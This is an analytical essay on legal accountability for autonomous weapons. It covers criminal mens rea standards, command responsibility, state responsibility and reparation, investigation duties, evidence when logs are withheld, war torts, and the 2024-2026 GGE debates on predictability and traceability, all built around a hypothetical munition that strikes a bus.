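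There is also some doubt about whose act the strike is. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that treat the actions of highly intelligent weapons as the weapons' own. According to Bo, Gaeta considers it unclear whether a prohibited attack caused by an AI failure counts as the user's act. Prosecutors would have a simpler case if they could focus on the launch, which a person undoubtedly carried out.

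### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because people cannot predict or control their behaviour well enough to answer for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for outcomes that they could foresee and control.
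2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon selects the wrong target, neither its programmers nor its commander could have foreseen or controlled that selection.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible, because it makes no sense to punish a machine.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for the resulting deaths.
5. A just war requires that someone be responsible for such deaths, so armies should not use these weapons.

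Few people dispute that machines cannot be responsible. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* accepts this and examines how the law would hold people responsible in practice. The claim that nobody could foresee or control the weapon's selection of targets is much more disputed. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* says the strength of the argument depends on how autonomous the machine is. It cites a definition under which a strongly autonomous machine acts for its own internal reasons and in light of its own experience. A recogniser that developers froze before issuing it does not fit this definition well, and testers can measure many of its errors.

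People can be at fault for deploying a weapon even if they could not foresee its particular victim. Someone who fires a rifle blindly down a street doesn't know who will be hit, but that is not an excuse. Similarly, if a commander knows that a munition behaves unpredictably in towns and launches it into one, its unpredictability is a reason to blame the commander. This argument works well where people knew about the danger or should have known. It doesn't establish fault when everyone took proper care and the weapon failed anyway, but accidents with ordinary weapons can also happen without anyone being to blame.

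A person can be morally at fault, however, without being guilty of a crime. Under the ICC's virtual certainty standard, knowingly taking a risk is not enough for guilt. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes this standard as increasingly out of step with the complexity of autonomous military operations. This gap in the law also covers a gunner who knowingly risks shelling a crowded market. States could narrow it by making reckless attacks a crime before the ICC.

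Even that change might not lead to many convictions. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that standards based on recklessness or dolus eventualis would better capture the guilt of people who knowingly accept a risk of killing civilians. But Bo thought that even these lower standards would not be met in most cases where people work with machines, because automation changes what people are aware of when they act. For example, an operator who has watched a munition select the correct target 200 times may not consider that the next target could be a bus, and so would not have consciously accepted that risk.

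Heller thinks a responsibility gap would matter only if it were larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. Bo replies that people should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She expects cases to depend increasingly on failures of supervision and on which risks people could foresee and understand. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In aviation, responsibility for accidents remained focused on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

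The person most at fault for the bus strike might be a developer who knew about the problem and concealed it, but convicting that developer of a war crime would be difficult. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or knowledge, and also that the developer's work caused the strike, was connected to an armed conflict, and was subject to the law of armed conflict. The last two could be hard to prove if the developer wrote the software years earlier in peacetime.

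### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Some lawyers have tried to close the gap with command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) identifies three basic elements: the accused must have had effective control over a subordinate, known or had reason to know about the subordinate's crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. At the ICC, it is enough that a military commander "should have known". This is much easier to prove than virtual certainty, so it would help prosecutors if the weapon itself counted as the subordinate.

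Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) support this approach in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. According to Spadaro, they compare a person's control over an autonomous weapon to a commander's control over soldiers, because the person can withdraw the weapon or limit where and when it operates. They also argue that a machine can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as attacking civilians, and that its superior can be liable even though the machine cannot be guilty. Lawyers already accept similar liability for a commander who failed to prevent a crime by a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity.

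Spadaro rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Soldiers can withdraw or restrict any weapon, but nobody treats a rifle as a subordinate for that reason. A commander must also be able to punish subordinates or refer them for prosecution, which is impossible with a machine. Soldiers are excused from criminal responsibility only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Spadaro also objects that extending command responsibility to machines would punish commanders for something close to negligence, or even without fault. This reading of current law is convincing because command responsibility depends on someone else having committed a crime.

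The doctrine still applies to the people who use the weapon. If an operator deliberately sends the munition against buses and the commander knows but does nothing, the commander may be guilty too. If the operator lacks the required intent or knowledge, there is usually no crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

Spadaro points out that the first malfunction may not be a crime but puts both people on notice. If they keep using the weapon, they can no longer claim ignorance of the fault, and the commander may have to suspend its use until engineers have corrected the fault. A later case could therefore depend on when the commander received an incident report. But one strike on a bus does not make another virtually certain, so at the ICC even a second strike might not lead to a conviction.

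### The incentive to remain ignorant

A standard based on actual knowledge gives people a reason to avoid learning too much. An operator who reads a warning about buses and then launches takes a greater legal risk than one who never reads the manual. Armies likewise have a reason not to investigate a strike, because the next commander can then truthfully claim not to have known about the fault. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's observation that a strike can kill civilians "while everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The person who estimates casualties can blame pressure from the commander, the commander can blame the estimate, and both can blame an AI system if one was involved.

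The law only partly limits this benefit. Judges can infer knowledge from circumstances, and many national courts treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. A commander cannot avoid liability for subordinates' crimes by ignoring reports about them. The duty to verify targets also requires people to look for relevant information, but breaching it is not in itself an international crime and may lead only to state responsibility.

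An army could require operators to confirm that they have read a list of a weapon's known faults before its launcher will arm. That would make it harder for them to claim ignorance later. But if the list contained 200 warnings, the confirmation would prove only that the operator pressed a button. A short warning about buses, shown during planning for a mission on a bus route, would be better evidence that the operator knew of the risk, and more likely to prevent a strike on a bus.

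### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more thorough way to establish responsibility before a launch. In an advance control directive, commanders would authorise a system's future actions before an operation, with expert advice and time to think. The directives would be used for systems that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people lose concentration. The idea comes from advance care directives in medicine, in which people specify the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

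Commanders would first have to learn how the system behaves by working with it in development, simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers could slow down a simulated missile defence so that commanders could examine each decision, or speed up a long underwater patrol. Devitt considers people morally responsible only if they were free and able to decide and could reasonably foresee the consequences. The preparation is meant to let commanders meet these conditions. If something went wrong, reviewers could compare what happened with what the directive allowed.

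In the bus case, a directive might state that the munition sometimes mistakes buses for launchers, that it may operate on this road only between midnight and 4 a.m., and that the commander accepts the remaining risk. A prosecutor would then have direct evidence of what the commander knew and accepted. If the operator launched at 8 a.m., the directive would also show that the operator had departed from the plan.

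The comparison with medicine is weaker in one respect, because patients consent to risks to themselves, while the passengers on the bus have not consented to any. A directive cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, and a vague one could spread responsibility instead of assigning it clearly. Devitt does not specify the legal rules or operational limits that a directive should contain, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for directives to work. A directive would help most with known faults, because nobody can authorise a risk they haven't discovered.

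### How much the person contributed

Even when a person approves each strike, the machine's recommendation may almost completely determine the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much the person contributes. They measure causal responsibility, the person's influence on outcomes, which is not the same as guilt. In their example of a weapon that classifies targets for an operator, *Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is whether the system attacks:

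Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether the system will attack a given object, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The result is 0 if the classification completely determines whether the system attacks and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a machine labels 20 of every 100 vehicles as targets. The operator approves strikes on 18 of them and never attacks an unlabelled vehicle, so the system attacks 18% of all vehicles. The calculation has three steps:

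- The overall uncertainty is *H*(*Z*) = −0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82, or about 0.680 bits.
- Each labelled vehicle has a 90% chance of being attacked, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.469 bits. The other vehicles have none. Since one vehicle in five is labelled, *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is 0.2 × 0.469, or about 0.094 bits.
- The operator's share is 0.094 / 0.680, or about 14%.

No strike could happen without the operator's approval, yet the operator's share is small. If the operator approved all 20, it would be zero.

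Douer and Meyer also modelled how the operator's share depends on skill, assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. The share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. In their model, the share is the same whether the operator must approve a strike or can only stop one, although the model ignores time pressure. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and that it may expose operators to blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

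The measure has serious weaknesses as a guide to blame. An operator who tossed a coin for each of the 20 labelled vehicles would have a share of about 43%, three times that of the operator who rejected two of them after careful thought. The measure also averages over many decisions, so it doesn't identify the cause of a single strike. For a munition that selects targets without human input after launch, the formula would give the operator a share of zero in those selections, even though the operator chose to launch it. A court could use a low share as evidence that an operator's approval had little effect, but not to decide how guilty anyone was.

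### Turkey's objection

At the GGE in September 2026, states disagreed about whether the law on individual responsibility was clear enough to put in mandatory terms. The draft text said that states "must ensure" individual accountability. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate accepted that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but said it was "unsettled" how this applies when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. The delegate said it was unclear which individual would be responsible and on what factual basis. Turkey asked for "should ensure" instead, but was willing to accept "must uphold" as a compromise.

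The Chair replied that the text included traceability, predictability and reliability because of this difficulty. He referred to Pakistan's delegate, who had argued earlier in the session that nobody could establish individual accountability after an engagement without traceability and explainability.

The Chair's reply deals with the factual part of Turkey's objection. Good records can show who launched the munition, what warnings they had read and whether they could have stopped it, but they don't determine which mental standard a court should apply. If the records proved that an operator had read a warning about buses and knowingly taken the risk, a court using the ICTY's standard could convict, while the ICC would probably have to acquit.

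## Who must investigate, and who answers when no individual is guilty?

A state can be responsible for an unlawful engagement even if nobody is guilty of a crime. If courts acquitted everyone involved in the strike on the bus, the state whose forces launched the munition might still owe reparation for the 12 deaths. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001, in articles that lawyers widely regard as customary law. The humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that these articles also cover wrongful acts involving AI.

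Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually simple for armed forces because soldiers are organs of the state. What they do in that role counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

A weapon that selects its own targets does not change this. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) bases attribution on the commander's decision to use the weapon, so a court need not decide whose act the strike was. Crootof thinks the result is the same whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier (*War Torts*, 2016). The GGE's draft also ruled out transferring responsibility to machines, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026).

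Pacholska also proposes that courts could treat a weapon able to rewrite its own rules of operation as an agent of the state. They could then hold the state responsible without first finding that a commander did wrong. No such weapon exists yet, and no court has applied the law in this way.

### Whether an unforeseeable error is a breach

If trials had revealed no problem with buses and the commander had taken every feasible precaution, the attack would have been an honest and reasonable mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Some regard the rule as objective, so an attack on civilians breaches it whatever the attacker believed. They point out that Additional Protocol I requires wilfulness for the grave breach of attacking civilians but does not mention it in the basic rule. Others reply that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent,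 which an honest and reasonable mistake would exclude.

Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in state practice and the few relevant cases. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the rare bodies that could decide whether states had broken IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It did not hold Eritrea responsible for the damage, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent.

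A mistake is much harder to excuse if the attackers skipped a feasible check. Pacholska imagines an automated gun guarding a base near the front. Villagers fleeing an attack approach at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and do not respond to warnings. If human sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile and the commander authorises fire, she sees no breach, provided nobody could feasibly have done more. If the gun fires without any such confirmation, she considers it a breach of the rules on both precautions and distinction, for which the state is responsible.

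By the same reasoning, the state may have breached its duty to take precautions in the bus case if the commander could have closed the road or used a munition with a data link, even though nobody expected a bus. If nothing more was feasible, on the second view the state owes the families nothing. This gap comes from IHL rather than the software, since the families would be in the same position if a soldier had made the mistake.

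A state might also call the error a malfunction. In a hypothetical from Albader (2023), a government deploys a weapon to save lives, but it immediately malfunctions and attacks everyone, including civilians. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as force majeure, which excuses the state. Under the 2001 articles, this defence requires an unforeseen event or irresistible force, beyond the state's control, that made it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot use the defence if its own conduct produced the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

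Lightning that disabled a munition's steering might qualify. A recogniser that mistakes roof vents for a launch tube is different, because the error results from its training, and the state chose, tested and issued the recogniser. Pacholska notes that an overlooked design fault could make the state responsible for an inadequate weapons review. Whether the state breached its obligations will therefore often depend on what happened in testing and planning, so an inquiry has to examine those as well as the strike.

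### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and either try or extradite them. Customary law requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities. Human Rights Watch (2015) adds that human rights law obliges states to investigate and prosecute gross violations.

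Most of these duties concern crimes, but the strike on the bus may not have been a crime. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of armed conflict, published *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. Its 16 non-binding guidelines separate criminal investigations of suspected war crimes from administrative investigations, which can deal with other violations. Under the guidelines, criminal investigations should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. Administrative investigations may matter more for autonomous weapons. An army that stopped investigating the bus strike as soon as it had ruled out a war crime might never discover that its tests of the weapon had included no buses with roof vents.

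An inquiry can begin only if someone knows about the strike. When a munition has no data link, its operator may know only that it did not return, and the first report of civilian casualties may come from a hospital or a victim's relative. CIVIC (2023), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, recommends that armies have ways to receive allegations from outside the military and coordinate with civil society groups.

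The army should then secure the records before anyone reuses the launcher. Investigators would copy the launch settings, operator's commands and screen recordings, calculate hashes of the copies, and give one set to a custodian outside the unit. They would also collect any transmissions from the munition and ask for video from other aircraft and witnesses.

They also need to preserve the software version. Engineers will want to fix the fault quickly, which could save lives, but an update might erase the only copy of the model used in the attack on the bus. Investigators can avoid this conflict by archiving the model, its supporting code and an unused munition from the same batch before engineers repair the rest.

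Investigators should interview the operator and commander before showing them the log, because people can unknowingly adjust their memories to fit what they have just seen. Investigators should ask them what they expected the munition to attack and what warnings they had received. They also need to question people who were not at the launch, including the testers and the lawyer who reviewed the weapon. If a witness might be a suspect, investigators should involve prosecutors early, because a statement the army compelled someone to make may be unusable at trial.

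Besides replaying the strike, investigators should run the archived software on stored footage from earlier missions. If the software scores 40 other buses above the attack threshold, they have found a systemic fault, and perhaps earlier strikes that nobody had questioned. CIVIC wants inquiries into remote strikes to review both the footage and the decision process, including the quality and sources of the intelligence. For the bus strike, that would mean asking why planners thought the road had no civilian traffic.

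Someone independent should review the result. An officer from another brigade may be independent of the commander but not of the procurement office that bought the weapon. The manufacturer's engineers know the software best but have an interest in blaming the operator. They could help run the replay, provided an outside specialist chooses the tests and can repeat them.

### Proof when one side holds the data

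A state that accuses another of a breach normally has to prove it. The passengers' state might have the wreckage and the survivors' accounts, while the attacking state holds the log, the model and the test reports. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, faced a similar imbalance in access to evidence in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. It held that Albania's control of the waters did not, alone, prove that Albania knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But it recognised that such control often prevents the victim state from obtaining direct proof. That state could therefore rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided that these left no room for reasonable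 doubt.

The evidence against Albania was strong. Albania had watched the channel so closely that its forces had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the British swept the channel for mines, Albania protested about the sweep but not about the minefield. It also never held an inquiry into the explosions, although Greece opened one at once.

Naval experts appointed by the court estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, with the nearest mine only 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night they sent out a blacked-out motor vessel, and observers at an Albanian lookout post could see and hear it. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. By 11 votes to five, they held Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths.

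This reasoning rests on control of territory, so a court would have to extend it to control of an autonomous weapon's data. There is a good case for doing so, since in both situations the victim lacks direct proof because the other side controls access to it. The passengers' state could assemble its own evidence from serial numbers on fragments, reports of similar strikes on buses, and tests on an unexploded munition of the same type. If the munition's recogniser labelled most local buses as launchers, judges could infer that competent trials would have revealed the fault.

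The victim state may not seize evidence in another state's territory without its consent. The United Kingdom swept the Corfu Channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The judges relied on the evidence from the sweep but ruled that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty, though they treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance.

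### What a missing log can prove

In the same judgment, the judges were cautious about what they inferred from a refusal to disclose evidence. They asked the United Kingdom for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships had been sent to spy on Albania's defences. The United Kingdom refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges decided that they could not draw from this refusal any conclusion different from those supported by what the ships had actually done. Albania's failure to investigate did count against it, but only as one of several facts that supported the same conclusion.

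A missing log is stronger evidence that a strike was unlawful if logs are rarely missing after lawful strikes. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 30% chance that a strike was unlawful. The table uses invented rates to show how that chance changes when the attacking state produces no record.

| Record not produced | Missing after lawful strikes | Missing after unlawful strikes | New chance that the strike was unlawful |
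|---|---|---|---|
| Memory inside a munition that always destroys it | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Launch record of an army that withholds many records | 50% | 60% | 34% |
| Launch record of an army that usually discloses | 2% | 20% | 81% |

In the last row, for example, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02), or about 81%. We can infer nothing from the loss of the munition's memory, because the explosion always destroys it. A missing launch record is suspicious if the army normally produces such records, but even a probability of 81% leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt.

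This gives armies an incentive to withhold everything, because a routine refusal is uninformative, while an army that is usually open attracts suspicion the first time it refuses. States could correct this by agreeing in advance which records an army must keep and show to investigators. A court could then treat an unexplained gap as a breach of that duty, or require the attacking state to show that it had taken proper precautions. Without such a rule, the Corfu Channel judgment supports using a state's refusal to produce a log to strengthen other evidence, but probably not to replace it.

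### Military secrets and trade secrets

Armies have good reason to keep logs secret, since an enemy could use them to build better decoys. Manufacturers may also refuse to disclose a model or its training data because competitors could copy them. If the army did not buy the right to inspect the model, the manufacturer could refuse even the army's own investigators.

Much of the dispute can be resolved without publishing any of this. A neutral expert could run a replay on the army's premises and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether the munition carried the approved software, whether the bus was inside the search area and what score the bus received. Judges could examine sensitive material in a closed session. The expert would still need to verify that the army had supplied the right model and the original log, because the answers depend on both.

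A manufacturer's claim to secrecy deserves less weight than a military one. Confidentiality agreements can protect its commercial interests, and an army can demand access for investigators before it signs the contract. Article 36 points out that civilian rules on automated data processing already make explicability part of the response to people harmed by it. The bus passengers' families could receive an account of what went wrong without seeing any code. But all these arrangements depend on the attacking state's cooperation, and the International Court of Justice could not force the United Kingdom to hand over its naval orders.

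### Reparation and payments to victims

A state responsible for an illegal act must make full reparation. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* cites the classic 1928 statement of this principle, that reparation must as far as possible wipe out the act's consequences. Reparation cannot undo a death, so the state would owe compensation and perhaps a formal apology.

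The families would struggle to enforce this. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. By Crootof's count, 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the court's jurisdiction as compulsory as of 2016, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. If a family sued in its own country's courts, the foreign state would usually be immune.

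After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran brought a case against the United States, which contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault.

Armies also make ex gratia payments, which are voluntary and do not admit legal responsibility. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Such payments can reach families without a trial or a replay. But the army decides who receives them and how much, and it need not explain what happened. Pacholska argues that a payment does not show whether a strike was lawful, because states pay for both lawful strikes and obvious violations.

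### War torts

Crootof wants victims to have a right to compensation that does not depend on convicting anyone. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. She uses "war torts" to mean serious violations of IHL for which a state is responsible, and argues that states should be strictly liable for war torts caused by their autonomous weapons. Victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, but the state could defend itself by showing that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

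Her main argument is that it would be nearly impossible to trace an accident to a particular careless designer or operator. Strict liability would also affect how often armies use these weapons. Suppose that, despite every reasonable precaution, two of every 100 munitions an army launches hit a bus, and each strike does $5 million of harm. If states were liable only for carelessness, the army's state would owe nothing. Under strict liability it would owe $10 million for every 100 launches, or $100,000 a launch, and the army might stop using the munition against targets of little value.

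Crootof suggests that a special tribunal could hear these claims. A victim's own government may not want to confront a powerful state, and victims often cannot afford to sue one themselves, so independent officials would bring cases on their behalf.

The 2016 proposal covers only violations of IHL, so if a reasonable mistake is not a violation, the families would still receive nothing. Crootof (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) argues that a permanent system is needed because special bodies, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, help only particular groups of victims.

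If liability covered only autonomous weapons, armies would also have a reason to add a token approval button and call a weapon semi-autonomous. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* proposes a limited form of strict liability for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which would remove that incentive.

### Claims against the manufacturer

Families might instead sue the company that made the recogniser. Rethinking SLIC points out that tort law does not require the same mental element as a war crime, so families might only need to show that the company carelessly failed to test the software on buses. But Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, says, "You don't really have liability in war". He contrasts the victims with the US military, which could sue a supplier over a bad product.

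American law gives military suppliers two strong defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected them against claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defence might not fit a learned recogniser well, because a government that specified only a 95% detection rate has not clearly approved a design that responds to roof vents. The supplier also has to disclose only the dangers it knows about, which gives it some reason not to look for others.

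The second defence concerns combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies involved in making the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that neither owed a duty of care to people the military used force against in combat, even by mistake. Relatives of the bus passengers would probably lose in an American court for the same reason.

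Suppliers can argue that they should not pay for an army's decision to send a munition down a bus route, and that they would pass the cost on to the government anyway. It might be better for the state to compensate the families and then, if the software was at fault, recover the money from the supplier under their contract. The families would not have to overcome the supplier's legal defences, and the supplier would still have a reason to test its software on buses.

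### Would strict liability do more harm than good?

Strict liability that applies only to autonomous weapons could discourage armies from using them even when they are safer. Suppose an autonomous munition hits a bus in one of every 100 attacks, while artillery does so in three. If a state must pay $5 million for each bus the munition hits but nothing for those hit by artillery, liability adds an average of $50,000 to the cost of each autonomous attack, which gives the army a financial reason to use artillery even though it kills more civilians.

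Crootof's broader proposal from 2022 is less likely than the narrow version to distort a state's choice of weapons, because the state would have to pay whichever weapon it used. Artillery would then cost it $150,000 an attack, three times as much as the munition. But a system covering every weapon would be far more expensive for states and therefore harder to negotiate.

States may refuse both. Crootof acknowledges that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage and that few have come into force, but she argues that states often object more to moral blame than to paying. The United States offered compensation within days for the Iranian airliner it shot down, and years later it paid millions of dollars without admitting fault. Crootof also predicts that public anger after a catastrophe caused by an autonomous weapon would lead courts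 to stretch criminal law unless another form of accountability existed.

The airliner case is good evidence that a state may pay if it can avoid admitting guilt. It is weaker evidence that states would accept a binding duty, since a government that pays voluntarily decides how much to pay and to whom. The prediction about criminal law is harder to assess because no such catastrophe has tested it.

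Withheld logs would matter much less under strict liability for all civilian harm. The families would have to prove only whose munition hit the bus, and a serial number on a fragment might be enough for that. They could claim without knowing why the recogniser scored the bus at 0.83 or what the operator had read.

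## What have states agreed on understanding, explanation and record-keeping?

No treaty requires a state to log what an autonomous weapon does or to be able to explain why. Some states have accepted similar duties in their own military policies, which they can change at will. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed by consensus on elements for a possible international instrument, after removing all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

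### National and allied policies

The US directive, DoDD 3000.09, deals specifically with autonomous weapons, while the other main policies cover military AI in general. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including "Explainability and Traceability". The UK Ministry of Defence set out five principles, including "Understanding", in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and in 2024 issued a directive, JSP 936, on putting them into practice. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

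| Policy | Understanding before use | Explanation and records | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Weapons must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" | Relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology and data sources | Binds the Pentagon |
| NATO principles | AI has "explicit, well-defined use cases" and undergoes testing within them | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by allies |
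| UK principles | Relevant individuals must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | Designers must build in ways to achieve this understanding | Ministry policy |
| Political Declaration | Users have enough training to "sufficiently understand" capabilities and limitations | Defence personnel can audit methods, data sources and documentation | Not legally binding |

Under all four policies, the people who must understand the system work for the state or alliance that uses it. An army could comply with all four and still tell the families of the bus passengers nothing. The wording in the table also mostly covers how engineers build and document a system, and doesn't specify what a weapon must record during an engagement. An army with good development records might therefore be unable to show what its munition's camera captured before the munition hit the bus.

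No foreign state or victim can directly enforce these policies. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive, which the White House told it to review in 2026, and no ally can insist on the old wording. The policies may still be useful as evidence, because if an army's own rules require realistic testing, its lawyers will find it hard to argue in court that such testing was not feasible.

### The drafts of 2024 to 2026

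The GGE decides by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a text. Its Chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the rolling text in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, with partial revisions between them. The May version limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The Chair later removed this limit, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

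The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covered foresight in much more detail than record-keeping. It prohibited the use of LAWS if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It also recommended that the people responsible for using a weapon be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. States were to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood".

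The draft required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents after an engagement, but it did not mention logs. It did not list any of the four terms as a requirement for the weapons.

This draft had no legal force, and according to its opening lines, no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. The measures on testing and training were recommendations that applied "in addition to" states' legal obligations. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the Group to delete that phrase and negotiate the text into a binding instrument.

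UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version of the rolling text from 5 June and a draft final report from 7 July. The four terms were back by July. France and Stop Killer Robots later welcomed this as a reintroduction, which suggests that the terms had also appeared in a version before December 2025.

In August the Chair suggested broader wording, under which autonomous weapons should identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and their functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable. He dropped the word "adequately", which had qualified predictability and reliability in the July draft. The provision was still a recommendation, introduced by "should".

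### The case for the four terms

States debated this wording on 2 September. The United Nations transcripts of the debate are machine-generated and unofficial, so they are reasonably reliable for each delegation's arguments but not for its exact words.

In Pakistan's view, people need predictability to judge beforehand whether a use would be lawful, and reliability for that judgement to hold. They need traceability and explainability to investigate and establish accountability afterwards. Pakistan therefore saw the four terms as connecting the draft's provisions on human control with those on accountability.

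Brazil made a similar division. It derived predictability and reliability from the legal need to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and considered explainability and traceability fundamental to accountability. Italy added that people who understand how a system reaches a result can look for bias in it. This is a reason to want explanations before use as well, when developers can still correct the system.

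The ICRC called the terms "bridging concepts" that help people comply with IHL, and argued that the Group should do more than restate existing law. It cited the Convention's 1996 protocol on mines, which sets general rules on attacks and adds specific restrictions for mines and booby traps. Ireland pointed out that the protocol even contains engineering requirements.

This is a good precedent for technical rules, but the rules on mines are much more precise than the draft on autonomous weapons. For example, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. An engineer can test a batch of mines against that figure. The draft contained no comparable measure of predictability, so two states could test the same munition and disagree about whether it was predictable enough.

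### The case against them

Russia objected to mentioning predictability, traceability and explainability without definitions, because it did not know what the terms meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates considered an appropriate level of predictability and reliability very important. However, it noted that the Group had no agreed technical or legal definitions, and it did not want the terms to become absolute technical requirements. India had reservations about explainability and traceability for much the same reason.

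The debate showed that "traceable" could mean different things. The UK used it for the ability to reconstruct an AI system's data and the logic behind its outputs, which it distinguished from tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. India proposed that states trace and keep records of the weapons themselves, to prevent terrorists from acquiring them. A register of serial numbers would serve India's purpose, but it would not show why a munition attacked a bus.

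Norway replied that the Group was preparing elements for future work, not the final instrument, so it did not need exhaustive definitions yet. According to the United Nations, Nottingham University, which attended as an observer, offered a definition of each term the next day. It defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly. These definitions came with only about a day of the session left and would have needed more work, but they show that the problem was solvable.

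The United States also had concerns about the terminology, although the Pentagon's own AI principles have included "traceable" and "reliable" since 2020. This makes it harder to argue that the words are too vague to use at all. But a state can interpret its own policy as it likes, while other states might hold it to their reading of an international text.

Some delegations worried that the Chair's wording required certainty. France, Australia, Turkey, Singapore and Japan wanted to restore "adequately" or a similar qualifier. Norway thought nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was willing to consider the change. A qualifier would have answered the objection that no complex system is perfectly predictable, but it would have left open how much predictability is adequate for, say, a munition searching a town.

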